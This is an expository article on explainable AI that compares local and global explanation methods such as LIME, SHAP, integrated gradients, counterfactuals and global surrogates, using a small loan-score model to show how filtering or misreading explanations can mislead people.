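# Local and global explanations of neural network predictions, and how filtering them can mislead the reader

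## From a model's prediction to what a person is told about it

Explainable artificial intelligence is the branch of machine learning that tries to explain to people why a model produced its outputs. A loan applicant may want an explanation to contest a refusal, a doctor to check whether a diagnosis rests on medical evidence, and a developer to find the fault behind an error. A *local explanation* accounts for one output on one input, such as the refusal of one applicant. A *global explanation* describes how the model behaves over a stated range of inputs, such as all the applications a bank received last year.

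People seldom see a full explanation, whether local or global. Before showing it on a screen or putting it in a letter, someone usually cuts it to a few items, averages it, smooths it or rewrites it as prose. Any of these changes can lead the reader to believe something about the model that the full explanation would not have supported.

### What a network computes, and why its weights are not an answer

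A neural network computes numbers from a list of numerical *features*, such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture, an applicant's income and debts, or codes that stand for fragments of text. Each layer of the network multiplies the incoming numbers by its weights, adds up the results and passes the sums through a simple non-linear function. The list of numbers that an internal layer computes for a given input is called an *activation*. The last layer produces a score, such as the probability that a borrower will default. In a language model, it produces a probability for every possible next fragment of text; the system picks a fragment, appends it to the text and runs the network again. Training adjusts the weights over many examples until the outputs are good enough, without anyone choosing individual weights or giving reasons for them.

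A neural network's weights and input determine everything it computes. Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Explanations*, therefore call a list of every operation and parameter a perfectly complete explanation, but note that such explanations are hard for people to interpret. One of their examples is ResNet, an image classifier with about 50 million parameters that performs some 10 billion arithmetic operations to classify a single picture. Models have since become much larger. In October 2026 the French company Mistral published the weights of a model with a trillion parameters (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*), and Willison (2026), on his weblog, puts two other recent models at 2.4 and 2.8 trillion. Anyone can download weights like these, but they don't explain why the model gave one reply and not another.

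Another difficulty, besides size, is that a network's parameters form one long vector with no obvious division into parts, as Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) observe in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. The natural candidates for parts, such as single neurons or whole layers, do not always match a single computation that people can understand. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues split the weight matrices into many simple pieces, looking for a division in which only a few pieces matter for any given input. They applied this method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, about one fifteen-thousandth the size of Mistral's, and describe the understanding it gives as unfinished.

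Some recent results look like exceptions. In November 2026, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, could read the 17,253 weights of a small network without any tools and name the game the network had learned to play. Astra also found a flaw in the weights of a small language model that sent it into repetitive loops, and raised the model's score on a set of mathematics problems from 7.9% to 48.1% by editing 0.016% of the weights. A day later, *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* (Goedecke, 2026) replied that the game networks were easy to read. Each input corresponded to a labelled cell of the playing grid ("agent", "moving objects"), so three lines of code produce a map of the first layer's weights in which a person could recognise several of the games. *Can an LLM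 Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) raises a similar worry about image networks. A network with 32 × 32 inputs and ten outputs looks, from its shape alone, like one for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs.

The repair of the language model is harder to attribute to such clues. But even on the strongest reading, these results concern a network's purpose or a general fault in its behaviour. Explaining why a network gave a particular applicant a particular score still requires a method designed to produce explanations.

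### Four links from the model to the reader

The route from a prediction to a person's understanding of it has four links:

- the **model**, which computes the output;
- the **raw explanation**, the full output of an explanation method before anyone removes or rewords anything;
- the **displayed version**, which is what the person sees;
- the **belief** about the model that the person forms.

An *explanation filter* is any step that selects, shrinks, groups, smooths or rewords parts of the raw explanation before it is displayed. This is a working name, since the literature has no settled term for such steps.

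A lender in the United States that refuses an application for credit must send the applicant the "principal reasons", and the official interpretation of the rules requires these to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, note that the regulator withdrew its guidance on complex algorithms in 2025 but that the duty still stands. They examine a procedure that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed for choosing the reasons. A model first estimates the applicant's probability of default. The explanation method then compares the applicant with an approved reference profile and divides the difference in score among factors such as credit history. Each factor receives an *attribution*, a number for its share in the output, and the full list of attributions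 is the raw explanation. The procedure selects the few factors with the largest attributions, and the letter lists only those. The applicant who reads it may conclude that paying off one credit card would have secured the loan.

Errors can enter at every step between a model's prediction and what a person is told about it. The model may reject a creditworthy borrower, or rely on a feature that just happened to coincide with default in its training data. A good explanation reveals that kind of error.

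The raw explanation may misdescribe the model. One way to catch this is to replace the model's weights with random ones, which erases what it learned, and run the explanation method again. If the explanation stays the same, it explains nothing about the model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) takes this result from earlier work by Adebayo and colleagues.

The filter may drop something the reader needed even when every attribution is correct. Suppose four factors contributed almost equally to a refusal and the letter has room for two. The American rules forbid leaving out any factor that was a principal reason, but a letter of fixed length may not have room for all of them.

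Finally, the reader may go wrong even when the explanation is sound. Participants in *CoAX* (2026) used bar charts of attributions to predict an AI's classifications. They often looked only at the largest bars and turned to the smaller ones when a case seemed close. One participant gave up on the charts after some guesses based on them were wrong. *Over-interpretation* means drawing a conclusion that an explanation does not state or support. The applicant with the credit card is an example, because an attribution divides up a difference from a reference profile but does not establish what a single change would have done.

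*See What I Mean?* (Labarta, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) describes the published framework closest to this chain. It separates the algorithm that generates an explanation, the display, and the reader's perception, comprehension and interpretation, with interpretation connecting the explanation back to the model. To test the effect of display, 455 people viewed heat maps, which colour the regions of an image that contributed to its classification, in three colour schemes. Visually impaired participants performed about as well as the others but with less confidence, and a scheme designed for accessibility sometimes widened the gap. Across all participants, average accuracy was 51% and average confidence was 73%, so people were much more confident than their accuracy justified. The framework treats display mostly as form, such as colour, contrast and the choice between text and image. It has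 no separate stage for removing content, so the chain described here includes the filter as its own link.

### Faithfulness, fidelity and plausibility

*Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation reflects what produced the model's output. For example, a hospital model might detect pneumonia partly from a mark that one ward's scanner leaves on its images. A faithful explanation would point to the mark, even if a doctor would prefer an explanation that points only to the lungs.

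*Fidelity* is narrower. It measures how often a *surrogate model*, a simple model fitted to imitate a complex one, gives the same output as the complex model. If a short decision tree and a network agree on 95 of 100 loan applications, the tree's fidelity on those applications is 95%, though the tree may have computed its answers differently. Treating fidelity as proof of faithfulness assumes that models with the same predictions also share the same reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, identify this assumption behind much of the research on language processing. Shanklin and colleagues note, however, that some researchers treat "fidelity" and "faithfulness" as synonyms.

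*Plausibility* is how convincing an explanation looks to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a system with an extra component, trained on explanations that people wrote, that writes an explanation for each decision. These explanations will tend to sound right whether or not they reflect how the system made the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg also imagine a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because the judge has no reason to doubt it. Sun (2026), in the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, likewise warns that unfaithful explanations can give users unjustified confidence in a model's outputs.

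Sun adds *utility*, whether an explanation helps people reach their goal, but an explanation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users trust the better-looking highlights and so make better decisions, although the highlights carry no information about how the model decided. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because anyone able to judge would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

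Tests of an explanation therefore have to compare it with the model's behaviour. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. Other tests edit the input. For a set of highlighted words, *sufficiency* measures how far the model's score falls when only those words remain (a small fall is good), and *comprehensiveness* measures how far it falls when they are deleted (a large fall is good). Shanklin and colleagues prove that the two measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite order.

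Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same explanations differently. For example, a made-up model might score film reviews by adding 0.6 if a review contains "superb", "delightful" or both, and 0.3 if it contains "recommend". A review with all three words scores 0.9. Highlighting only "superb" gives fairly good sufficiency, because that word alone preserves 0.6 of the score, but zero comprehensiveness, because "delightful" still adds the 0.6 after "superb" is deleted. Highlighting only "recommend" gives lower sufficiency, because the word alone preserves only 0.3, but higher comprehensiveness, because deleting it lowers the score by 0.3.

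Shanklin and colleagues think neither measure is mistaken. A faithful explanation must make an accurate claim about the model, but highlighting a set of words doesn't specify the claim. It could mean that these words were enough for the output, or that the output depended on them. The choice between these readings has to depend on what people use the explanation for. A bare statement that an explanation "is faithful" is therefore hard to assess. Jacovi and Goldberg also distrust such statements because an explanation approximates the model's reasoning and so by definition loses information. They would ask whether it is faithful enough for a given purpose.

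### Descriptive and persuasive explanations

If some loss of fidelity is unavoidable, its purpose matters. Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, distinguishes two strategies. A *descriptive* strategy produces the explanation with the highest fidelity that its chosen form allows. A *persuasive* strategy gives up some of that fidelity to better fit the reader's knowledge, expectations or tolerance for complexity.

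An explanation can be "persuasive" in this sense without any dishonesty, as in Herman's main example, which is routine. A researcher fits a decision tree, a branching series of simple questions, to a complex model, finds that the tree is 40 levels deep, and removes everything below level ten so that people can read it. The deep tree is the raw explanation and the cut is a filter. A short explanation can still be descriptive, because Herman lets the chosen form include a limit on size. A ten-level tree would be descriptive if it had the best fidelity possible at ten levels.

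Herman is concerned about researchers judging explanations by how people respond to them. People understand and trust a model more readily when it matches what they already expected. If their expectations are wrong, an explanation will eventually score well on a test of understanding or trust because it repeats their mistake. Publication makes this worse because researchers publish and copy the methods that score well. One remedy Herman suggests is to produce the descriptive explanation first, check it against the model with ordinary metrics, and only then adapt it to the reader.

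Gilpin and colleagues consider it unethical to offer a simplified description of a system to increase trust if users cannot understand the description's limitations, and worse if the simplification hides undesirable features of the system. They want systems to offer more detailed descriptions as well, even if these are somewhat harder to read. That would help a reader who suspects that something is missing, but a reader of a short and convincing explanation may not suspect this.

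### A loan score small enough to check by hand

With a large network it is hard to establish what a filter removed, because nobody has the full account to compare against. A very small model avoids the problem. Let a lender compute a loan score *f* from three features:

*f* = 3*r* + 2*el*

Each feature takes the value +1 or −1:

- *r* is the repayment record: +1 if good, −1 if poor.
- *e* is the employment type: +1 for a salaried applicant, −1 for a self-employed one.
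- *l* is the length of the loan: +1 if long, −1 if short.

The three features are independent and both values of each are equally likely, so each of the eight possible combinations describes one applicant in eight. A higher score favours the applicant.

The repayment record adds 3 to the score or subtracts 3, regardless of the other inputs. Employment type and loan length affect the score only through their product, which adds 2 when the two values have the same sign and subtracts 2 when their signs differ. A salaried job therefore raises the score of an applicant who wants a long loan and lowers the score of one who wants a short loan.

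## Explaining a single prediction

A local explanation of the loan score accounts for one applicant's score, such as the 5 that a salaried applicant with a good repayment record gets when asking for a long loan. Depending on the method, the explanation may attribute 0, 1 or 2 of those points to employment type. Each figure correctly answers a different question, and a reader who sees only the figure can easily mistake which question it answers.

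### Near an input, at an input, or against a baseline

Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning*, define a local explanation as a simple model that imitates the complex one in the neighbourhood of one input. Let *f* be the complex model, *x* the input, and *B* the set of all inputs within a chosen distance of *x*. A simple model *g* is a local explanation of *f* at *x* if it meets two conditions:

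- the error of *g* in imitating *f* on *B* is at most a small tolerance *ε* above the lowest error that any model of the chosen type can reach there;
- the complexity of *g*, for example its number of rules or non-zero weights, is at most a fixed limit *κ*.

The definition does not guarantee a good imitation, because it compares *g* only with other models of the same type. If *B* contains all eight kinds of loan applicant, the best linear imitation of the score is 3*r*, and its value is off by 2 for every applicant.

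Other local methods do not fit anything to a neighbourhood of the input. A gradient describes the model at the input. Shapley values and integrated gradients compare the input with a baseline, such as a black image or the average applicant, which may be very different from it. These two methods are local only in the sense that they explain a single output. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace attributions to five choices: what it means for a feature to be absent, what to compare the input with, which path to follow between the two, which altered inputs count as near, and which quantity to pass back through the network's layers. Every method depends on at least one of these choices, and users rarely see them.

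### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". It needs only the model's inputs and outputs, and works in five steps:

1. Describe the input by parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of an image. Each part is present (1) or absent (0).
2. Make many altered copies of the input by switching off random selections of parts.
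3. Run the model on each copy *z* and record the output *f*(*z*).
4. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance *D* from the original: *π*(*z*) = exp(−*D*(*x*, *z*)² / *σ*²). The number *σ* sets the width of the neighbourhood.
5. Select at most *K* parts with the lasso, a form of regression that sets most weights to zero. Then fit a linear model *g* to those parts by minimising the weighted error Σ *π*(*z*) (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))².

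The weights of *g* are the attributions. The limit *K* means that LIME shortens its explanation before anyone designs a display.

Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. LIME attributed one prediction to words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", a reliance that the accuracy figure did not reveal. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

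The loan score shows how much depends on *σ*. Let switching off a feature mean giving it its other value, let *D*² be the number of switched features, and fit *g* to all eight combinations. If each switch cuts a copy's weight to a third, the fitted model for the applicant with *r* = *e* = *l* = 1 is

*g* = 3*r* + *e* + *l* − 0.5

For this applicant, *g* gives 4.5 instead of 5. In a narrower neighbourhood the weights of employment type and loan length rise towards 2, and in a wider one they fall towards 0. A LIME weight is therefore a coefficient in the linear formula that best approximates the model on altered copies of this input, given a particular weighting of those copies. People easily mistake it for the weight that the model itself gives the feature. The loan score has no such weight for employment type, because its effect depends on the length of the loan.

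Ribeiro and colleagues warn that a linear model may fail if the complex model is highly non-linear even close to the input, and they suggest showing users an estimate of how well the linear model fits. Maratea and Ferone (2021), in *Pitfalls of Local Explainability in Complex Black-Box Models*, reply that people most need explanations in these difficult regions. They add that two runs of LIME on the same input can give different explanations, because LIME makes its copies of the input by changing it at random.

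Switching parts off also produces inputs unlike anything in the training data. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) show a brain scan that a classifier correctly labels as a tumour. When they black out irrelevant regions, the label flips to "healthy", although the tumour is still visible. LIME and the Shapley methods described next calculate attributions from the classifier's outputs on such altered inputs, so they may treat the irrelevant regions as evidence for a tumour. Sridhar and colleagues fit a small correction to the classifier's outputs. The resulting explanations of brain scans do better on sufficiency, but they describe the corrected classifier rather than the original one.

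### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. In an explanation the players are features and the payoff is the model's output. Let *v*(*S*) be the expected output when only the features in the set *S* are known. The Shapley value of feature *i*, out of *M* features, is

*φᵢ* = Σ [ |*S*|! (*M* − |*S*| − 1)! / *M*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

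where the sum runs over every set *S* that leaves out *i*. The formula amounts to revealing the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging the change in expected output at the moment when feature *i* appears. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, gave the name SHAP to Shapley values calculated in this way for a model's predictions.

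For the loan score, the expected output with nothing revealed is 0, the average over all applicants. Revealing the repayment record moves it by 3*r* in any order. Revealing employment type before loan length changes nothing, because a long and a short loan are still equally likely; loan length then brings in the whole of 2*el*. In the opposite order employment type brings in all of it. On average each receives half, so the Shapley values are:

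- repayment record: 3*r*
- employment type: *el*
- loan length: *el*

For the applicant with *r* = *e* = *l* = 1, the contributions to the score are 3, 1 and 1, which add up to 5. If the same applicant wants a short loan (*l* = −1), the contributions are 3, −1 and −1, which add up to 1.

Each value measures how much learning the feature moves the expected output towards the actual one, averaged over all orders in which the features can be learned. Readers often mistake it for the effect of changing the feature. Employment type has a value of 1 for the applicant with the long loan, but if that applicant were self-employed, the score would drop by 4, from 5 to 1. Sarpong and Commey consider confusing attributions with causal effects a major source of misinterpretation where the stakes are high.

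Lundberg and Lee prove that only Shapley values have all three of these properties: the attributions and the base value add up to the output, missing features receive zero attribution, and a feature's attribution never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. The proof takes *v* as given, but *v* can be defined in more than one way. The *conditional* version averages over the inputs that normally accompany the known features, while the *marginal* version fills in the unknown features without regard to the known ones. As Sarpong and Commey note, the two agree only if the features are independent, as they are in the loan score.

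Suppose instead that a lender's score is 3*r*, where *r* is the applicant's repayment record, and that in its data all salaried applicants have good records and all self-employed applicants have poor ones. For a salaried applicant, the marginal version assigns 3 to the repayment record and 0 to employment type. The conditional version assigns 1.5 to each, because knowing the employment type reveals the record. A lender that has to report the factors its model "actually considered or scored" and relies on the conditional version would then name employment type, which the model never uses.

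### Gradients and integrated gradients

The gradient lists the rate at which the output changes as each feature changes slightly from its current value. For the loan score, the rates are 3 for *r*, 2*l* for *e* and 2*e* for *l*, so they are 3, 2 and 2 when all three features are 1. Multiplying each rate by its feature's value and adding the results gives 7, but the score is 5, so readers are wrong when they treat the rates as contributions to the output, as they often do.

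Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a starker example. The function 1 − max(0, 1 − *x*) rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1, and is flat from there on. At *x* = 2 the gradient is 0, although *x* is the only input and is responsible for the whole output. Their remedy, *integrated gradients*, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline *x′* to the input *x*:

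IGᵢ = (*xᵢ* − *x′ᵢ*) × ∫₀¹ ∂*f*(*x′* + *α*(*x* − *x′*)) / ∂*xᵢ* d*α*

The attributions now add up to *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x′*), a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness.

With all three features at 0 as the baseline, the attributions for the loan applicant with *r* = *e* = *l* = 1 are again 3, 1 and 1. With *r* = *e* = *l* = −1 as the baseline, which is a self-employed applicant with a poor record who wants a short loan and scores −1, the attributions are 6, 0 and 0. Both sets are complete. Employment type receives 0 in the second set because the product *el* is 1 at both ends of the line. Integrated gradients divide the difference between this output and the baseline's output among the features along a straight path. Readers can mistake the result for a feature's general importance, especially if the display does not mention the baseline. In images, the usual baseline is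 black, so every black pixel receives exactly 0, even if a dark patch identifies the object.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values can differ even with the same baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues take a model that outputs the smaller of two numbers, with inputs 1 and 3 and a baseline of 0 for both. Integrated gradients attribute the entire output to the first input because it is the smaller number all along the path from the baseline. Shapley values attribute half the output to each input. The researchers call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

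### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a different input that would have led to a different decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed such explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it or obtain a better one in future. As Carrillo, Cantú and Noriega (2021), in *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models*, describe them, they look for the smallest change that alters the predicted class:

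minimise *d*(*x*, *x′*) subject to decision(*x′*) ≠ decision(*x*)

where *d* measures the size of the change.

Suppose the lender approves scores of 2 or more. A salaried applicant with a good record who wants a short loan scores 1, and the lender refuses. Either asking for a long loan or becoming self-employed would raise the score to 5. The two changes are equally small if *d* counts changed features, so the lender has to decide which one to mention. Making both changes would return the score to 1. The Shapley values of −1 for employment type and −1 for loan length don't show this, and might well lead the applicant to change both.

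A counterfactual gives the smallest change that would have reversed the decision. It does not identify the features that mattered most, though people may read it that way. Here it includes only loan length or employment type. It leaves out the repayment record, which contributes 3 points, because that record is already good.

### Does the explanation depend on what the model learned?

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) ran the random-weights check described earlier on several methods, randomising one layer after another, starting from the output. They also trained a second network on shuffled labels, so that it could only memorise them. An explanation of what the original network learned should change in both tests.

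Plain gradients and Grad-CAM, which builds its map from a late layer of the network, both passed. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values as it moves back through the layers, failed because its maps hardly changed even when the whole network was random. Its maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model.

After Adebayo and colleagues had randomised many of a network's layers, the integrated gradients map still showed the outline of a bird, and its ranking of pixels by absolute value stayed similar to the original. When they included the signs, the correlation between the rankings fell to zero almost as soon as they began randomising. A heat map that shows only absolute values therefore hides the signs, which are the part of the explanation that depends most on the model.

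Later work has made a pass or a fail harder to interpret. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the images, and that guided backpropagation passes on tasks built to control for this. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) showed that uninformative maps can score well, so the test cannot rank methods. The result also depends on how similarity is measured. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), an image classifier's built-in explanation map looks like a clear failure by cosine similarity, which was 0.963 between the map and its randomised version, but the tenth of the image ranked most important in each map overlapped by only 0.109, about what chance would produce.

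The test is still useful with a suitable comparison. *GNN-VIEW* (2026) applied integrated gradients to a weather-forecasting network and to five randomised copies. The trained network's explanations were always less similar to the copies' explanations than the copies' were to one another. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to sparse autoencoders, which represent each of a language model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. Automatic scores for how well people could interpret these features were often similar for trained and random models.

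Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, changed what networks learned without destroying it. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three sets of photographs. In one set, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats; in another, it appeared on half of each; the third had none. The networks trained on the uneven set relied on the watermark. Their accuracy score (the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance) was 0.92 on similar photographs but 0.79 when the watermark no longer indicated the animal.

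Clark and colleagues then applied five attribution methods, including integrated gradients, to images with and without the watermark. The watermark's presence explained more than 45% of the variation in the importance given to that area of the image, while whether a network had learned to associate the watermark with dogs explained at most 3%. They conclude that attributions mostly highlight whatever stands out in the image.

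Two features of the experiment weaken that conclusion. Clark and colleagues took absolute values, which discarded the signs that had responded to randomisation in the 2018 tests. A watermark can also affect the output of a network that never saw one in training. The score of those networks fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when half the test photographs had a watermark. When a watermark does affect the output, it is correct to give it some importance in explaining that output. The result is much more damaging for anyone who uses heat maps to find out what a network has learned, as developers do when they look for faulty training data.

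### When methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who use local explanations at work. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. The data scientists accepted different numbers, since the methods use different scales, but they expected the same top features, in the same order and with the same signs. Krishna and colleagues based measures of agreement on these expectations. *Feature agreement*, for example, is the share of the top *k* features that two explanations have in common, and *rank agreement* also requires each shared feature to have the same rank in both.

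Krishna and colleagues compared six methods, including LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients, on four datasets. One network predicted risk scores for criminal defendants from seven features. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the feature rankings were negatively correlated for several defendants. Feature agreement looked better, but they calculated it on the top five of the seven features, and any two such lists share at least three. On news articles, rank agreement for the top eleven features was mostly below 0.1. On images, LIME's and SHAP's rankings of patches had a correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, ranked single pixels, and their rankings had a correlation of 0.001.

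Krishna and colleagues also showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people either followed an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know what to do. In a later survey, reported by *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (2026), 41.9% of respondents said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality.

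Recent comparisons of explanation methods find both conflict and agreement. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a study of credit risk, SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten features after averaging over applicants, but LIME's top feature, home ownership, ranked eleventh under SHAP. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.93 between GradientSHAP's and DeepLIFT's overall rankings of the signals in sleep recordings. For some signals, the two methods agreed less on individual stretches of a recording. The close overall match is not surprising, because Lundberg and Lee had already shown that DeepLIFT approximates SHAP under certain assumptions.

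Sarpong and Commey argue that it usually makes no sense to ask which of two conflicting explanations is correct, because the methods are used to answer different questions. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) likewise attributes the conflict to the methods' different mathematical aims. This fits the loan score, where 0, 1 and 2 are all correct values for employment type. But some conflicts come from errors, as when two runs of LIME disagree or blacked-out regions have distorted one of the explanations.

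Explanations can also conflict because the models differ. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) applied SHAP to different types of model that made the same predictions. The attributions still differed, as one would expect if the models reached the same answers in different ways.

Agreement between attribution methods is also weak evidence that the features they rank highly affect the model's output. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) studied how the language model GPT-2 Small represents the sentiment of film reviews. They trained a small classifier on 116 features from a sparse autoencoder and ranked the features by SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input. The rankings correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80. The researchers then altered each feature inside GPT-2 and measured how its preference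 for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word changed. The rankings correlated with the size of the change at only 0.20 to 0.28 and showed no reliable relation to its direction.

Part of this gap may arise because the attributions explained the small classifier, while the interventions acted on GPT-2 itself. Xie and Al-Moubayed also tested the attributions on edits with a known effect. When they added an emotional clause to a neutral sentence, the attributions identified the changed features with a score of 0.79, where 0.5 is chance. When they deleted the only emotional word from a sentence, the score was 0.52.

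## Explaining behaviour across many inputs

A model can have several correct global explanations, depending on the range of inputs they cover. In the loan score, 3*r* + 2*el*, moving an applicant from self-employed to salaried changes the score by 4*l*, so it rises by 4 for a long loan and falls by 4 for a short one. If long and short loans are equally common, the average change is 0. If 80% of applicants want long loans, it is 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 4 = 2.4, and if the lender offers only long loans, it is 4. Each figure is the correct average effect of a salaried job "across all applicants" for a lender with that mix of loans.

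"All inputs" means some distribution or region, such as last year's applicants, a test set, or every combination of values the application form allows. Even once the range is chosen, a global explanation has to compress many cases into one tree, curve or number, and each form leaves out different information.

### Global surrogates

A global surrogate is a simple model, usually a small decision tree or a list of if-then rules, that imitates a complex model across its whole range of inputs. A developer runs the complex model on many inputs and trains the simple model to predict those outputs instead of the true labels. An early example, Craven and Shavlik's TREPAN, extracted trees from neural networks in the mid-1990s, and *Concept Tree* (2019) builds on it.

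Few inputs reach the deep branches of such a tree, so there is little data for choosing the next split. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, generate new inputs that satisfy a branch's conditions and run the complex model on them. They tried this on a random forest, a model that combines many trees, which predicted diabetes risk from medical records. Among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, the forest rated people as lower risk if they had certain unrelated diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection. A physician suggested that these patients had probably seen a doctor recently and received advice that lowered their risk. None of the diagnoses was among the forest's 40 most influential features, because that ranking covers all patients and the effect exists only in this group. A tree can show such an effect if it imitates the forest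 well for that group.

For a surrogate *g* that imitates a model *f* on *N* inputs, the formula for fidelity is

fidelity = (1/*N*) Σ 1[*g*(*xᵢ*) = *f*(*xᵢ*)]

where the bracket counts 1 if the two outputs match and 0 if they don't. Each group of inputs affects this average only in proportion to its size. Suppose that all of a lender's applicants want long loans, 90% are salaried, and half of each employment group has a good repayment record. With the earlier threshold of 2, the lender approves salaried applicants with good records, who score 5, and refuses everyone else. The surrogate "approve if the repayment record is good" matches 95% of these decisions. The other 5% are the self-employed applicants with good records. They score 1, and the surrogate is wrong about every one of them.

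Here the surrogate would also mislead anyone checking the lender for unequal treatment. The lender approves half of its salaried applicants and none of the self-employed, while the surrogate approves half of each group. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) prove in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* that, in general, the surrogate's gap in approval rates between two groups differs from the model's gap by exactly the difference in the surrogate's average error on the two groups.

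Balagopalan and colleagues also measured how far fidelity for the worst-served group fell below the average on four datasets, with groups defined by sex or race. The largest shortfall for a global surrogate was 13.5 percentage points, for one that imitated a neural network predicting whether law students would pass the bar examination. For LIME's local models of the same network, the shortfall was 21.4 points. On the other three datasets, no global surrogate's shortfall exceeded 1.5 points. Training the surrogate trees on equal numbers from each group did not reliably help. The study did not examine combinations of characteristics because the samples were too small. In the loan example, fidelity is 50% for the self-employed as a whole but zero for those who also have a good record.

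*ReasonX* (2026) gives a separate fidelity for each leaf, or end point, of a surrogate tree. The loan surrogate has two leaves, and its fidelity is 100% for poor records and 90% for good ones. These separate figures narrow down where the errors are, but they cannot single out the self-employed because the tree never splits on employment type.

*Learning Global Transparent Models Consistent with Local Contrastive Explanations* (Pedapati, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2020) sets a stricter test. For each input, the surrogate must match the model's decision on the input itself, on a simplified version that the model still places in the same class, and on a slightly changed version that the model places in another class. The surrogate fails this test on a salaried applicant with a good record if the changed version is self-employed, because the lender's decision changes and the surrogate's does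 not. The test can therefore reveal the fault even in a sample with no self-employed applicants.

A surrogate can also match a model on every input. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes a result by Vidal and Schiffer, who showed how to convert any random forest into a single tree of minimal size with identical outputs. Even that tree may be far too large to read, and shortening it introduces errors, which again raises the question of whom those errors affect.

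### Partial dependence and accumulated local effects

A partial dependence plot shows how a model's average output varies with one feature. For each value *z* of feature *j*, an analyst gives everyone in the data that value, leaves their other features alone, runs the model and averages the outputs:

PD*ⱼ*(*z*) = (1/*N*) Σ *f*(*z*, the other features of *xᵢ*)

In the original loan population, where all eight combinations are equally common, the result for the repayment record is 3*r*, a line that rises from −3 to 3. For employment type, the result is 0 at both values. Making everyone salaried raises half the scores by 4 and lowers the other half by 4, so the plot is flat. A reader could easily conclude that the model ignores employment type, although changing it would change every applicant's score.

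Drawing a separate line for each applicant, known as an individual conditional expectation curve, reveals the rises and falls but not their cause, which here is the length of the loan. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (Herbinger, Wright and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that looks for the cause by splitting the data into regions where the individual curves have similar shapes. In a model of hourly bicycle rentals, the overall curve concealed that the effect of the hour peaked at rush hour on working days and followed roughly the opposite pattern on other days. A single split into working and non-working days removed 88% of the variation that came from such interactions.

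Herbinger and colleagues applied the same method to a classifier they had trained on risk scores that COMPAS, a commercial program for predicting reoffending, had given to 3,373 defendants. On average, the classifier predicted a slightly higher risk for African-American than for white defendants. When the method split the data into four regions by age and number of previous crimes, this difference was small in two regions but larger for people over 32 with more previous crimes and for younger people with few. The researchers caution against applying these results, which describe their own classifier, to COMPAS itself.

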